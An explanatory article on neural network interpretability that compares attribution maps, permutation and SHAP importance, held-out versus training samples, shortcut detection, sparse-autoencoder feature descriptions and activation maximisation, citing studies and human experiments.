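# Combining attribution methods on held-out samples to explain neural network behaviour

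## What do the different methods for explaining a neural network tell us?

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples, such as naming the object in a photograph, by adjusting a large number of internal values until its outputs fit the examples. A single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, so a person can learn almost nothing from the values about why the network gave one answer rather than another. Researchers have therefore built methods to explain trained networks. Some score the parts of one input by how much they contributed to the output. Others make or find inputs that strongly activate a chosen part of the network. The two kinds of result are easy to confuse and neither can replace the other, so studies often apply several methods to the same network, on inputs not used in its training.

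### Inside a trained network

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies an image classifier that is small by present standards but has every part that the explanation methods refer to. The classifier sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each photograph enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and passes through eight layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its *weights*, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Here that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's *activation*. The weights are set during training and do not change afterwards.

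The first five layers are convolutional, meaning each runs the same small detectors at every position in the image. The lowest layer has 96 detectors, each covering a 7-by-7-pixel patch. A *channel* is one detector with its activations at all positions, and a *unit* is either a single neuron or a whole channel.

At the top, the network computes a score S_c for each class c. A last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

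P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Explanation methods mostly work on the score before softmax, because a class's probability can rise without any new evidence for that class. If two classes both score 2, each gets a probability of 50%. If the second score then drops to 0, the first class rises to 88% even though its own score hasn't changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw scores for this reason.

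The *gradient* of a score lists, for each input value, the rate at which the score would change if that value changed slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to update them, whereas an explanation method keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input.

A gradient measures the slope of a network's score, which can be a poor guide to the score itself. In *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) point out that the gradient for a handwritten digit marks the pixels that, if changed, would make the digit belong more or less to its class, which differs from what makes it belong there now. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-line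 network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero because the function is flat from x = 1 onwards.

### Training, validation and test data

A *held-out sample* is an input that was not used to train the network under study. Developers usually divide their labelled data into three sets. The network learns its weights from the training set. Developers use the validation set to make choices during development, such as when to stop training, and keep the test set aside until the end, when they use it to measure how well the finished network does on new material. Test images therefore fully meet the definition of a held-out sample. Validation images very nearly do, because they influence training only indirectly. For example, Zeiler and Fergus trained on 1.3 million images and reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of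 each adjustment to the weights, whenever the error on the validation set stopped falling.

Researchers have explained networks with images from the training, validation and test sets. Zeiler and Fergus used validation images to show what units in the trained network respond to, and test images for their occlusion experiments. They tracked how units developed during training by taking the strongest activation among the training images. Simonyan and colleagues drew attribution maps for randomly selected test images. They also computed pictures of whole classes, starting from a blank image and adding the average training image to the result.

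### Local and global explanations

Simonyan and colleagues produced both of these explanations from one classifier, but they differ in scope. The attribution map is *local*, since it concerns a single prediction, while the picture of a class is *global*, since it concerns what the network does in general. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, makes much the same distinction, with global methods describing average behaviour across a dataset. The distinction isn't strict, because combining the local scores for many predictions can give a global ranking of features.

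From here on, "local" describes explanations of one prediction, and "global" describes explanations of the network or a unit in general. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the words differently, for two kinds of attribution that both explain one prediction. A local attribution describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the input, and a global one measures a feature's effect against a baseline. The paper's example is a model of the capital that two investments will yield after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient, which is local, ranks the second investment higher because an extra unit of money earns more there. But if someone put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the contributions are 1,050 and 100, so a global attribution ranks the first higher.

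### What each method takes in and returns

Several methods produce attribution maps, which hold one score for each part of the input. Software usually displays them as heat maps, often with red for parts that raised the output and blue for parts that lowered it.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each input value by its gradient. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain in *Not Just A Black Box* that this product approximates how the output would change if that value went to zero.

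*Integrated gradients* compares the input with a baseline, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the resulting scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which divides the difference between a model's actual prediction and its average prediction among the features. SHAP credits each feature with the change in the expected prediction when that feature's value becomes known. This change depends on which other features are already known, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the features could be revealed. The credits add up exactly to the difference between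 the actual and average predictions.

*Occlusion* hides one part of the input, runs the network again and records how far the output falls. Zeiler and Fergus did this by sliding a grey square across a photograph.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) passes the output score back through the layers by fixed sharing rules until it reaches the input.

| Family | Takes in | Returns | Question it answers |
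|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map (gradient times input, integrated gradients, SHAP, occlusion, LRP) | One input and one output score | A score for each part of that input | Which parts of this input contributed to this output, and how much? |
| Input optimisation | A starting input and a chosen output or unit | An altered or wholly synthetic input | What input makes this output or unit as strong as possible? |
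| Feature visualisation with an optimised image | A unit | A synthetic image | What pattern excites this unit most? |
| Feature visualisation with real images (reference samples) | A unit and a collection of images | The images that excite it strongly | Which real things excite this unit? |

Input optimisation and feature visualisation with an optimised image are the same procedure, also commonly called activation maximisation. It changes the input step by step while the weights stay fixed. The article *Feature Visualization* (2017) lists a neuron, a channel, a whole layer, a class score and a class probability as possible targets, and the procedure is the same for each. Choosing real images instead means searching through a dataset. The terminology has never been fully consistent, and the same article notes that some authors have used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

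*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution strictly, as splitting a single prediction into contributions from its features. Input optimisation and feature visualisation don't meet this definition, even where a study calls them "attribution methods", because they produce an optimised image and don't split a prediction. Occlusion is a borderline case. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, the output is 1. They show that integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while averaging over the orders in which inputs are added, as SHAP does, gives each input one half. Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion scores each input at 1, and the two scores add up to twice the output. These scores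 correctly measure the effect of removing each input, but they don't divide the prediction into shares.

The baseline of zero in that example is a choice. Sarpong and Commey stress that every additive method of this kind needs a reference, whether or not it is stated. The reference may be a black image, a dataset average or a grey patch, and the choice can determine the result. For example, integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel gets a score of exactly zero when the baseline is black, however much the network's answer depended on that pixel being black.

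### Where and what

Attribution maps and feature visualisations have opposite limitations, and Zeiler and Fergus tested a photograph of a car with text on it that shows both. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. This result shows where the important pixels are but not what about them mattered, because the square hides the round outline, the dark tyre and the hub all at once.

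The researchers also took the channel in the fifth layer that responded most strongly to the photograph, traced its activation back to the pixels, and compared the result with other images that activate the same channel. This showed that the channel responds to text, but the lettering was not why the network classified the photograph as it did. In a picture with several objects, the strongest channel responded to faces, while the class probability depended on a dog. In a picture of a Pomeranian, the channel's response and the class probability both depended on the dog's face, and covering that face while leaving a ball in view changed the prediction to "tennis ball".

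Three photographs can show that the mismatch happens, but hardly how often. Later work is consistent with this. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found that how strongly an input activates a unit does not always match how useful the unit is to the prediction. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a more general limit of feature visualisation, which shows what a network detects but not how it combines those pieces into a decision.

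Achtibat and colleagues give perhaps the clearest example of what a heat map leaves out. A network correctly labelled a photograph as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, and the heat map highlights the bird's head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe. The map doesn't show whether the colour or the shape of these parts was decisive, or how much they mattered compared with the feathers. The maps also almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the bird, so they are poor evidence of what separates one species from another. When the researchers broke the score down by channel, the most relevant feature for this prediction was a dotted texture, mostly on the bird's body, whereas someone who had seen only the heat map would probably have attributed the prediction to the head.

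The gap matters most when the network is wrong, because the user then wants to know what caused the mistake. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard et al., 2022) shows a picture of an astronaut on the Moon that a classifier labelled "shovel". An ordinary heat map does not explain the error. CRAFT's method, which searches the activations for recurring visual patterns, traced the error to two patterns, dirt (common in photographs of shovels) and ski pants (which people tend to wear when they clear snow). *Visual-TCAV* (2024) reports that a network classified an ox as a dalmatian, with a "spotted" pattern supplying more than half of the dalmatian score. A heat map marking the animal's coat would have been accurate, but a viewer would still have had to guess whether the network had responded to its colour, texture or spots.

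## Why explain samples the network was not trained on?

A network can handle a training input differently from a new one. If it has memorised the training input, details irrelevant to the task can determine its answer. This is why developers measure accuracy on unseen data. Whether explanations also need unseen data is less obvious and depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

### Permutation importance

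The question first came up over a simple global score. *Permutation importance* is the rise in a model's error when someone shuffles the values of one feature. *Permutation Feature Importance*, a chapter of the statistician Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, sets out the procedure. For n examples, first compute the model's average error:

e_orig = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

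Here f(xᵢ) is the prediction for example i, yᵢ is the correct answer and L measures how far apart they are. We then shuffle one column of the data, so that each example gets that feature's value from another example but keeps its other values. We compute the error again and call it e_perm. The feature's importance is the difference e_perm − e_orig, or sometimes the ratio e_perm / e_orig. The model stays fixed throughout. A difference of 0, or a ratio of 1, means that shuffling the feature did not change the error.

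Suppose a table lists 1,000 people, each with an identification number and a label, 0 or 1, that came from a coin toss. There is nothing to learn, but a flexible enough model can store the label that goes with each number. Its error on the training data, counted as the share of wrong answers, is 0. Shuffling the numbers gives each person somebody else's stored label, which is right about half the time. The error rises to 0.5, so the importance of the identification number is 0.5. (The ratio would involve dividing by zero, so the difference is the better choice here.)

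For 1,000 new people with new numbers, the same model might return the label of the nearest number it has stored. That label is right about half the time, so the error is 0.5 both before and after shuffling, and the importance is 0.

Both results are correct. The score on training data reflects the model's complete dependence on the identification number. Even for new people, shuffling the numbers would change the model's answer about half the time. But the number is useless for predicting a new person's label, which is what the score on unseen data reflects.

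### What the model uses and what helps it

Molnar originally left the choice between training data and new data to the reader. In an older version of his chapter *Feature Importance*, he trained a support vector machine on 200 examples with 50 random features and a random target. Its average error was 0.29 on the training data and 0.82 on new data, slightly worse than the 0.78 from always predicting the average. Many features looked important on the training data, but the importance ratios on new data were close to 1. The top feature, X42, had a ratio of 1.21 on training data and 1.04 on new data. A plot of the model's average output against X42 showed that its predictions did change with that feature, so the high training ratio correctly reflected the model's behaviour. Molnar wrote that he had no definite answer, and he computed the chapter's other examples on training data because the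 code was a few lines shorter.

In the newer chapter, Molnar advises using unseen data because overfitting can make irrelevant features look important on the training set. For readers who want to know which features the model actually used, he suggests measures that don't involve error, such as SHAP importance, which is the average size of a feature's SHAP scores over many predictions. Part of the old argument for training data therefore still holds, but Molnar now uses a different method to answer that question.

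Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, compared permutation importance with SHAP importance in a simulation. They drew 20 features and a target independently at random, so the best possible model would always predict the target's average. They then trained a boosted-tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. The model overfitted its small training set. All 20 features appeared irrelevant under permutation importance on test data, while SHAP importance showed which ones the model was using. The researchers call test-set permutation importance misleading for anyone who wants to know which features a model relies on, whether or not they help it generalise. For example, a lender's model may refuse a loan because of a meaningless feature.

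The choice between training and test data matters more for some models and features than for others. In *PFI*, a chapter on permutation feature importance, Dankers built a target from four features with weights of 2, 3, 1 and 4. For a well-tuned boosted model, the importance ratios ranged from 1 to 2.4 on test data and from 1.1 to 4 on training data. When Dankers deliberately overfitted the model, the test scores hardly changed, but the training scores became much more spread out. The four features kept the same order in every case. The choice of data may therefore change only the size of the scores when the features carry real information, but it determines whether any feature looks important when they are pure noise, as in Molnar's examples.

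### Does the argument carry over to attribution maps?

Unlike permutation importance, most attribution maps don't need the correct labels. They divide up the network's output whether it was right or wrong, so an over-optimistic error estimate from the training data can't affect them. Using unseen inputs also doesn't remove useless features from the map. If the network relies on noise, a faithful map of a new input should show that.

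A better reason to use held-out samples is that memorised examples can produce unrepresentative maps. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) use a simple model to show why, and compare its task to telling cows from camels. Each input combines a core feature (the animal), a shortcut (grass or sand in the background) and noise unique to that example. In their simulation, the background agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples, and the model learns the background faster than the animal.

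Without the noise, the model first learns to use the background, then learns to use the animal because the background gives the wrong answer for exceptions such as cows on sand. The noise lets the model fit each exception using details specific to that picture instead. This brings the training error to zero, so training no longer moves the model towards using the animal. On new pictures, where cows and camels appear equally often on both backgrounds, its predictions follow the background.

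The consequence for attribution maps follows from the arithmetic. The model is linear, so its score is a sum:

score = w_core · x_core + w_shortcut · x_shortcut + w_noise · x_noise

Gradient times input returns exactly these terms. Suppose a picture shows a cow on sand, where the shortcut term favours "camel". If the picture was in the training set, the model labels it correctly because the memorised noise pushes the output to "cow". The map would show the sand counting against "cow" and a scatter of incidental pixels overriding it. If the picture is new, its noise matches nothing the model has stored, so the noise term is close to zero. The model then answers "camel" because of the sand, and the map shows this. A researcher who looked only at training pictures could easily conclude that the model handles cows on sand.

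Deep networks also memorise training examples, though less neatly. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that detect tumours in images of prostate tissue. It defined an example as memorised if a network classifies it correctly when trained on it but wrongly when it is left out. To estimate how common this was, the researchers removed the hardest 5% of the training images and retrained. Networks that used ordinary images of stained tissue showed more memorisation. Networks that used infrared images relied more on misleading patterns shared by many images, and their test accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points after the hard images were removed. Using held-out samples protects an explanation against memorisation, but not against these shared patterns, because they can also affect how the network responds to new images.

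### Evidence from tables and forecasts

Most direct comparisons between training and unseen data come from models of tabular data. *LLpowershap* (2024) reports that noise features score lower on test data than on training data. However, its version of SHAP divides the model's error among the features, so the argument about permutation importance applies to it directly. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes earlier work that found ordinary SHAP importance can also be too high for uninformative features. One correction shrinks a feature's scores on the training data according to how well they agree with its scores on unseen data.

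Some researchers now reserve data for explanation alone. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, study how boosted trees share credit among correlated features, and average SHAP scores over independently trained models. They divide 5,000 synthetic examples four ways:

- 56% for training the models
- 16% for validation, which decides which of 200 models to keep
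- 8% for computing the SHAP scores
- 20% for testing the accuracy of the predictions

The researchers argue that SHAP scores on training data would be too high for features a model has memorised, making overfitting look like real importance. The explained samples also need to be separate from the validation set, because the models that were kept are the ones that happened to do well on it. Holding out 8% of the 5,000 samples leaves only 400 to explain.

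Forecasts need a different way of holding out data because the data have an order in time. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, predicted US inflation three months ahead with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each month they refitted the forest on the data available by then, made one forecast, and computed SHAP scores for that forecast with that month's model. They averaged the size of the scores over 208 forecasts. They also fitted one forest to the whole period and explained it on the same data, which they describe as the usual practice. The table gives the results for models trained on economic figures as they stood at the time, before later revisions.

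| Predictor | SHAP importance, same data for fitting and explaining | SHAP importance, unseen data |
|---|---|---|
| Current consumer price inflation | 0.761 | 0.834 |
| Payroll growth | 0.655 | 0.332 |
| GDP growth | 0.072 | 0.059 |
| PCE inflation (another price index) | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.025 | 0.107 |
| Treasury yield spread | 0.021 | 0.075 |

Payroll growth lost half its importance on unseen data, while the unemployment rate became four times as important. If memorisation only inflated scores, all of them should have fallen. The comparison also changes the models, because the right-hand column averages many of them, most trained on shorter histories. The results are therefore good evidence that the procedure affects importance scores, but weaker evidence that unseen data alone caused the change.

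### Evidence from neural networks

Direct measurements of how a neural network's attribution maps differ between training and unseen inputs are scarce. The closest come from research on privacy. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether an attacker could tell from an attribution map that a person's record was in the training set. For a map with scores v₁ to vₙ and mean μ, they computed how unevenly the scores are spread:

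Var(v) = Σ (vᵢ − μ)²

The attacker guesses that a record was in the training set if this number falls below a threshold. Half the records were in the training set, so blind guessing would be right 50% of the time. Gradient maps revealed a significant amount of information. Integrated gradients and LRP did too, though the attacks on them were weaker.

According to the researchers, training pushes the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, away from the training examples, so unseen examples more often lie near it. There, a small change in a feature affects the prediction more, and the scores vary more. On synthetic data, the link was absent when there were few features, became stronger as their number grew, and weakened again once there were so many that the model failed to learn.

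*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) later used the same signal, presenting attacks based on the variance of an attribution map and on its overall size. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations. Nine of the studies covered attempts to identify training records. The review concluded that no family of explanations is uniformly unsafe.

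So maps of training inputs can differ measurably from maps of unseen ones. But variance reduces a whole map to one number, and two maps with different variances can highlight the same object. The attacks don't show how often a person would draw a different conclusion from a training image than from a test image. This may be rare for a network that generalises well. Held-out samples still seem the safer default, since they are easy to set aside when data are plentiful and they match the conditions in which people will use the network.

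### Held out from the explanation

So far, "held out" has meant that the network did not train on an input. It can also mean that nobody used the input to build the explanation. Suppose a researcher looks at the ten test images that activate a unit most strongly, sees a wheel in each, and writes "detects wheels". The network never trained on those images, but they can't be used to test the description, because the researcher wrote it to fit them. Testing it requires other images, including some without wheels.

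Research on language models has made this second kind of holding out routine. Researchers often break a model's activations down with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to reproduce its input while using only a few of its own units, called features, at a time. There can be far too many features for people to describe, so another language model describes them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the procedure. The researchers record the passages that activate a feature and have a language model describe what they share. They then check whether a language model given only the description can predict which passages will activate the feature.

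*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one set of articles to write descriptions of features and another to test them, with about 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each. Two language models write descriptions, and each tests the other's. To describe a feature, a model receives up to ten of the passages that activate it most strongly, plus five from each quarter of its activation range. The test uses up to 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that don't. A harder version draws the inactive passages from places where a similar feature is active, which should catch descriptions that are too vague. For example, the description "scientific writing" might separate a feature's passages from random text, but not from other scientific writing.

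*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) keeps its descriptions fixed during scoring, so nobody can adjust them to fit the test passages. As a second precaution, it averages the score over all 1,000 sampled features, including those whose descriptions match none of the passages that activate them.

The test articles in such studies were not used to produce the description, but the language model may have trained on them. This is hard to rule out for a model trained on the web, because developers collect enormous amounts of public text and often don't publish a full list of it. Even a full list would not be enough, because the same passage can appear elsewhere as a copy, a quotation or a light rewrite. Text written after the training data were collected is a better choice, though new pages also repeat old ones.

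A drawback of using text far from the training data is that some features may never activate on it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 5% of one autoencoder's features never activated on a sample of passages 1,024 tokens long. On text closer to the training data, only 1% never activated, even though the passages were a quarter as long. Inactive features are probably a worse problem than some overlap with the training data when the aim is to describe features, but the overlap matters more for claims about how the model handles new material.

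### What test data from the same source miss

Developers usually make a test set by dividing one collection at random, so any shortcut in the collection ends up in both parts. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case. Some of the horse photographs in a standard image collection had a source tag, a small line of text near the edge, and an image classifier had learned to use the tag as a sign of a horse. The test photographs had the tag too, so the problem didn't show up in the test accuracy. It was visible in heat maps made with LRP, which marked the tag instead of the animal. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture a horse.

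Explaining the network's predictions on the held-out photographs therefore revealed a shortcut that measuring accuracy on the same photographs had missed. This depended on someone recognising that the tag wasn't part of a horse. A shortcut that looks like a natural part of the picture would be harder to spot.

Researchers can learn more from accuracy if they first sort the test data into groups. Bayat and colleagues report results for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the label is correlated with another attribute. A network with ordinary training classified 95.6% of test images correctly overall, but only 47.2% in its worst group. The horse classifier would presumably have shown a similar gap if someone had scored photographs with and without the tag separately. However, researchers need to know about the shortcut beforehand to sort the data this way.

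Testing a network on data from a new source can expose a shortcut that nobody has thought of. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The X-rays of people with and without the disease came largely from different sources, so a network could do well by recognising the source. The networks were accurate on test images from the same sources but much less accurate on images from other hospitals.

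The drop showed that something was wrong but not what, so the researchers used two kinds of explanation. Attribution maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including text markers near the edges of the images. The researchers also used a generative network to redraw X-rays from one class to resemble the other, which helped show what differences a classifier could exploit. Bayat and colleagues mention that researchers have also found COVID-19 networks relying on whether the patient was standing or lying down. Outside data would not necessarily expose this shortcut, because other hospitals may also X-ray their sickest patients lying down.

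### Choosing the samples

A researcher with thousands of held-out images can still mislead by showing the six with the most convincing maps. The simplest safeguard is to draw the samples at random before looking at any explanation. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) averages integrated gradients maps over 500 randomly selected test images from each of several datasets, including X-rays, and shows correct and incorrect predictions separately. If a network is right 95% of the time, its mistakes barely affect a combined average, even though they are often what the user most wants to understand.

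A stated rule for choosing samples can work as well as a random draw, and sometimes better. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines the 100 features whose removal damages the model most and 100 random active features, so readers can see whether the striking cases are typical. A rule also helps with rare groups. If one picture in 50 shows a cow on sand, a random sample of 100 will contain about two, so it makes sense to sample that group separately and report its true share of the data.

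The samples must also be independent of the training data, and leaving them out of training does not guarantee this. Oh and colleagues cut each tissue slide into many small tiles, and tiles from one patient can look very similar. They therefore put all of a patient's tiles in either the training set or the test set, and repeated the experiment with 15 random divisions of the patients. Accuracy on stained tissue fell from 90.1% in training to 83.9% in testing, and on infrared images from 87.6% to 76.4%. Splitting the tiles at random would probably have hidden part of that gap, and the tiles chosen for explanation would have included some that the network had nearly memorised.

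Neighbouring dates cause the same problem. Sea temperatures change slowly, for example, so a study of El Niño has to keep its training and test periods apart. Later information can also leak into earlier data through revisions. Agyekum and Obese ran their unseen-data procedure again with the final, revised economic figures. PCE inflation rose from sixth place among nine predictors to first, and its importance rose from 0.039 to 0.778. Every month they explained was held out from the model that forecast it, but the revised figures contained corrections that no forecaster could have had at the time.

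## How does optimising an input show what a network responds to?

If no held-out image contains the pattern that excites a unit most, a search through those images can return only the nearest match. Input optimisation avoids this limit by building the input from scratch. But the result may look unlike anything the network will receive in use, and then it is unclear how much it reveals about how the network handles real inputs.

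### The procedure

Let s(x) be the activation of the chosen unit on input x. The aim is to find the x that maximises

s(x) − λR(x)

Here R(x) is a penalty for properties the researcher doesn't want, such as noise, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The search has five steps:

1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Choose a starting input, either all zeros or random noise. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) starts from normally distributed noise the size of a training photograph.
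3. Run the network and compare the output with the target. For a unit in an image classifier, the target is usually just "as high as possible". For a network that forecasts a quantity, it can be a particular value.
4. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient with respect to the input, and move the input a small step η in that direction: x ← x + η · ∂[s(x) − λR(x)]/∂x.
5. Repeat. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use 1,000 steps for every image.

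The simplest case is a unit that computes 3x₁ + x₂. Without a penalty, both inputs grow forever. With R(x) = x₁² + x₂² and λ = 0.5, the gradient is (3 − x₁, 1 − x₂). Starting from (0, 0) with η = 0.1, the input moves to (0.3, 0.1), then to (0.57, 0.19), and converges to (3, 1). These are the unit's weights, so for a single linear unit the optimised input shows what the unit computes.

Optimising an input is harder for a deep network because s(x) has many separate peaks. The starting point determines which peak gradient ascent climbs, so different starting points can lead to different images.

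### Why the raw result looks like noise

If researchers optimise the pixels of an image with no penalty, they usually get something like television static that activates the unit very strongly. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to the gradient, which often has large components at high frequencies (rapid changes from one pixel to the next). Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Networks are sensitive to fine patterns that people barely notice. Adversarial examples, which are photographs altered very slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer, rely on the same weakness.

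The most direct remedy is a penalty, such as those that *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes on extreme pixel values and on total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Total variation is much higher for static than for a smooth shape.

Another remedy is to shift, rescale or rotate the image by small random amounts during the optimisation, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) does after each step. A pattern that works only when every pixel is in the right place loses its effect after a shift of one pixel, whereas an eye or a wheel still activates the unit.

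Researchers can also optimise the waves that add up to form an image, instead of its pixels. Each wave has a frequency, a strength (its magnitude) and a position (its phase). Zhu and Cangelosi adjust these waves, convert the result back into an image at every step, and also apply random transformations. MACO, a method from 2023, fixes the magnitudes at those of natural images and optimises only the phases, so the result can't contain more fine detail than a typical photograph.

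The strongest constraint is a learned image prior, in which a generative network trained on real pictures produces the image and the optimisation adjusts only that network's input. The results look far more natural, but Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) point out in *VITAL* that nobody can then tell which parts come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

The same objection applies in a milder form to every remedy. For example, if a penalty pushes the image towards smoothness, a smooth result is poor evidence that the unit responds most strongly to smooth shapes.

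Even a well-constrained optimum tends to be more extreme than any real input. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the technique to a model that predicts brain activity, and optimised a stimulus for the brain area that responds to faces. The predicted response was roughly four times as strong as for a photograph of a face. The optimisation found a stimulus that matches the model's face-related tuning better than photographs can, but the paper cautions that the model isn't treating it as a face in any everyday sense.

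### Which images help people more?

Optimised images are meant to separate the features that activate a unit from those that merely appear alongside them. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so a few photographs of dogs can't show whether a unit responds to the eye or the whole face. An optimised image might contain only eyes, which would suggest that the unit responds to the eye. If this works, people who see optimised images should predict the unit's behaviour better than people who see photographs.

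Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), using channels from many layers of Inception V1, an image classifier. Participants saw either optimised or real reference images for a channel, then had to pick which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The other photograph hardly activated it at all. The real images came from the validation set.

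People were right 82% of the time with optimised reference images and 92% of the time with real ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Their correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds sooner with real images. When they had only one reference image, they were right 65% of the time if it was optimised and 73% if it was real. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing channels whose optimised images looked especially clear made no significant difference.

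The task somewhat favours real references, because the photographs that people had to judge were also real. Borowski and colleagues chose it deliberately, since users want to understand how networks respond to natural inputs. The task is also easy, because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range, so it doesn't show how well people would do with the moderate activations that make up most of a network's activity.

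In the follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) directly tested the claim about causes. They started with a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, one with a square patch where it reduced the activation most and the other with a patch where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. Each of five groups of 50 crowdsourced participants saw a different kind of reference.

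| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimised images | about 67% |
| Nine real images, real images blurred except for the key patch, or five real and four optimised images | 66–67% |

Optimised images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. The 60% result without references suggests that people can often guess which part of a photograph matters, perhaps because covering the main object usually reduces the network's response most.

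The mixed set is the most relevant here because researchers often show both kinds of image together, expecting each to make up for the other's weaknesses. The combination brought no improvement in this test. But the mixed set replaced four real images with optimised ones instead of adding to them, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from showing people more images.

### Do optimised images take the same path?

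One possible reason for these disappointing results is that a network processes optimised images differently from real ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) designed a check for this in *Don't trust your eyes*. If an optimised image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units on its way through the network as a photograph of a cat does.

They used the units in the last layer of Inception V1, because each of these stands for a known class. For ten randomly chosen classes they made ten optimised images each. At every layer they then measured how similarly the network responded to pairs of images, using the rank correlation between the two sets of activations. They put the results on a scale with two fixed points:

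- 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, such as two cats.
- 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane.

Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between photographs and optimised images of the same class was close to 0. The activations for a cat photograph were about as different from those for an optimised "cat" as from those for a picture of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

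Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since an optimised image can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. The mismatch in the middle layers is more serious because those layers respond to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should contain a cat's parts. The rise in similarity near the end is only weakly reassuring. Optimisation directly increases the final class score, so the layers just before it would probably become more similar whichever path the activation took through the earlier layers.

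The check covers one network and one way of making optimised images, the method from the 2017 article *Feature Visualization*. It tests only whether the network processes these images as it processes photographs, so an image that passes could still mislead in other ways. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its accuracy barely changes.

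### When can a maximum be trusted?

Geirhos and colleagues then asked how well a researcher could use a perfect visualisation to predict a unit's activation f(x) on a new input. Perfect here means that the optimisation always succeeds, so the researcher receives the inputs that activate the unit most and least, along with both activations.

A guess halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem shows that, for neural networks in general, no method of reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit, there is another with the same visualisation on which the method's prediction is wrong by at least half the range.

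The proof uses simple functions. For example, two units can each have one input x between 0 and 1, with an activation of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises linearly to 1. The second rises linearly to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 the activations are 0 and 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A second theorem shows that the researcher can't even be sure whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

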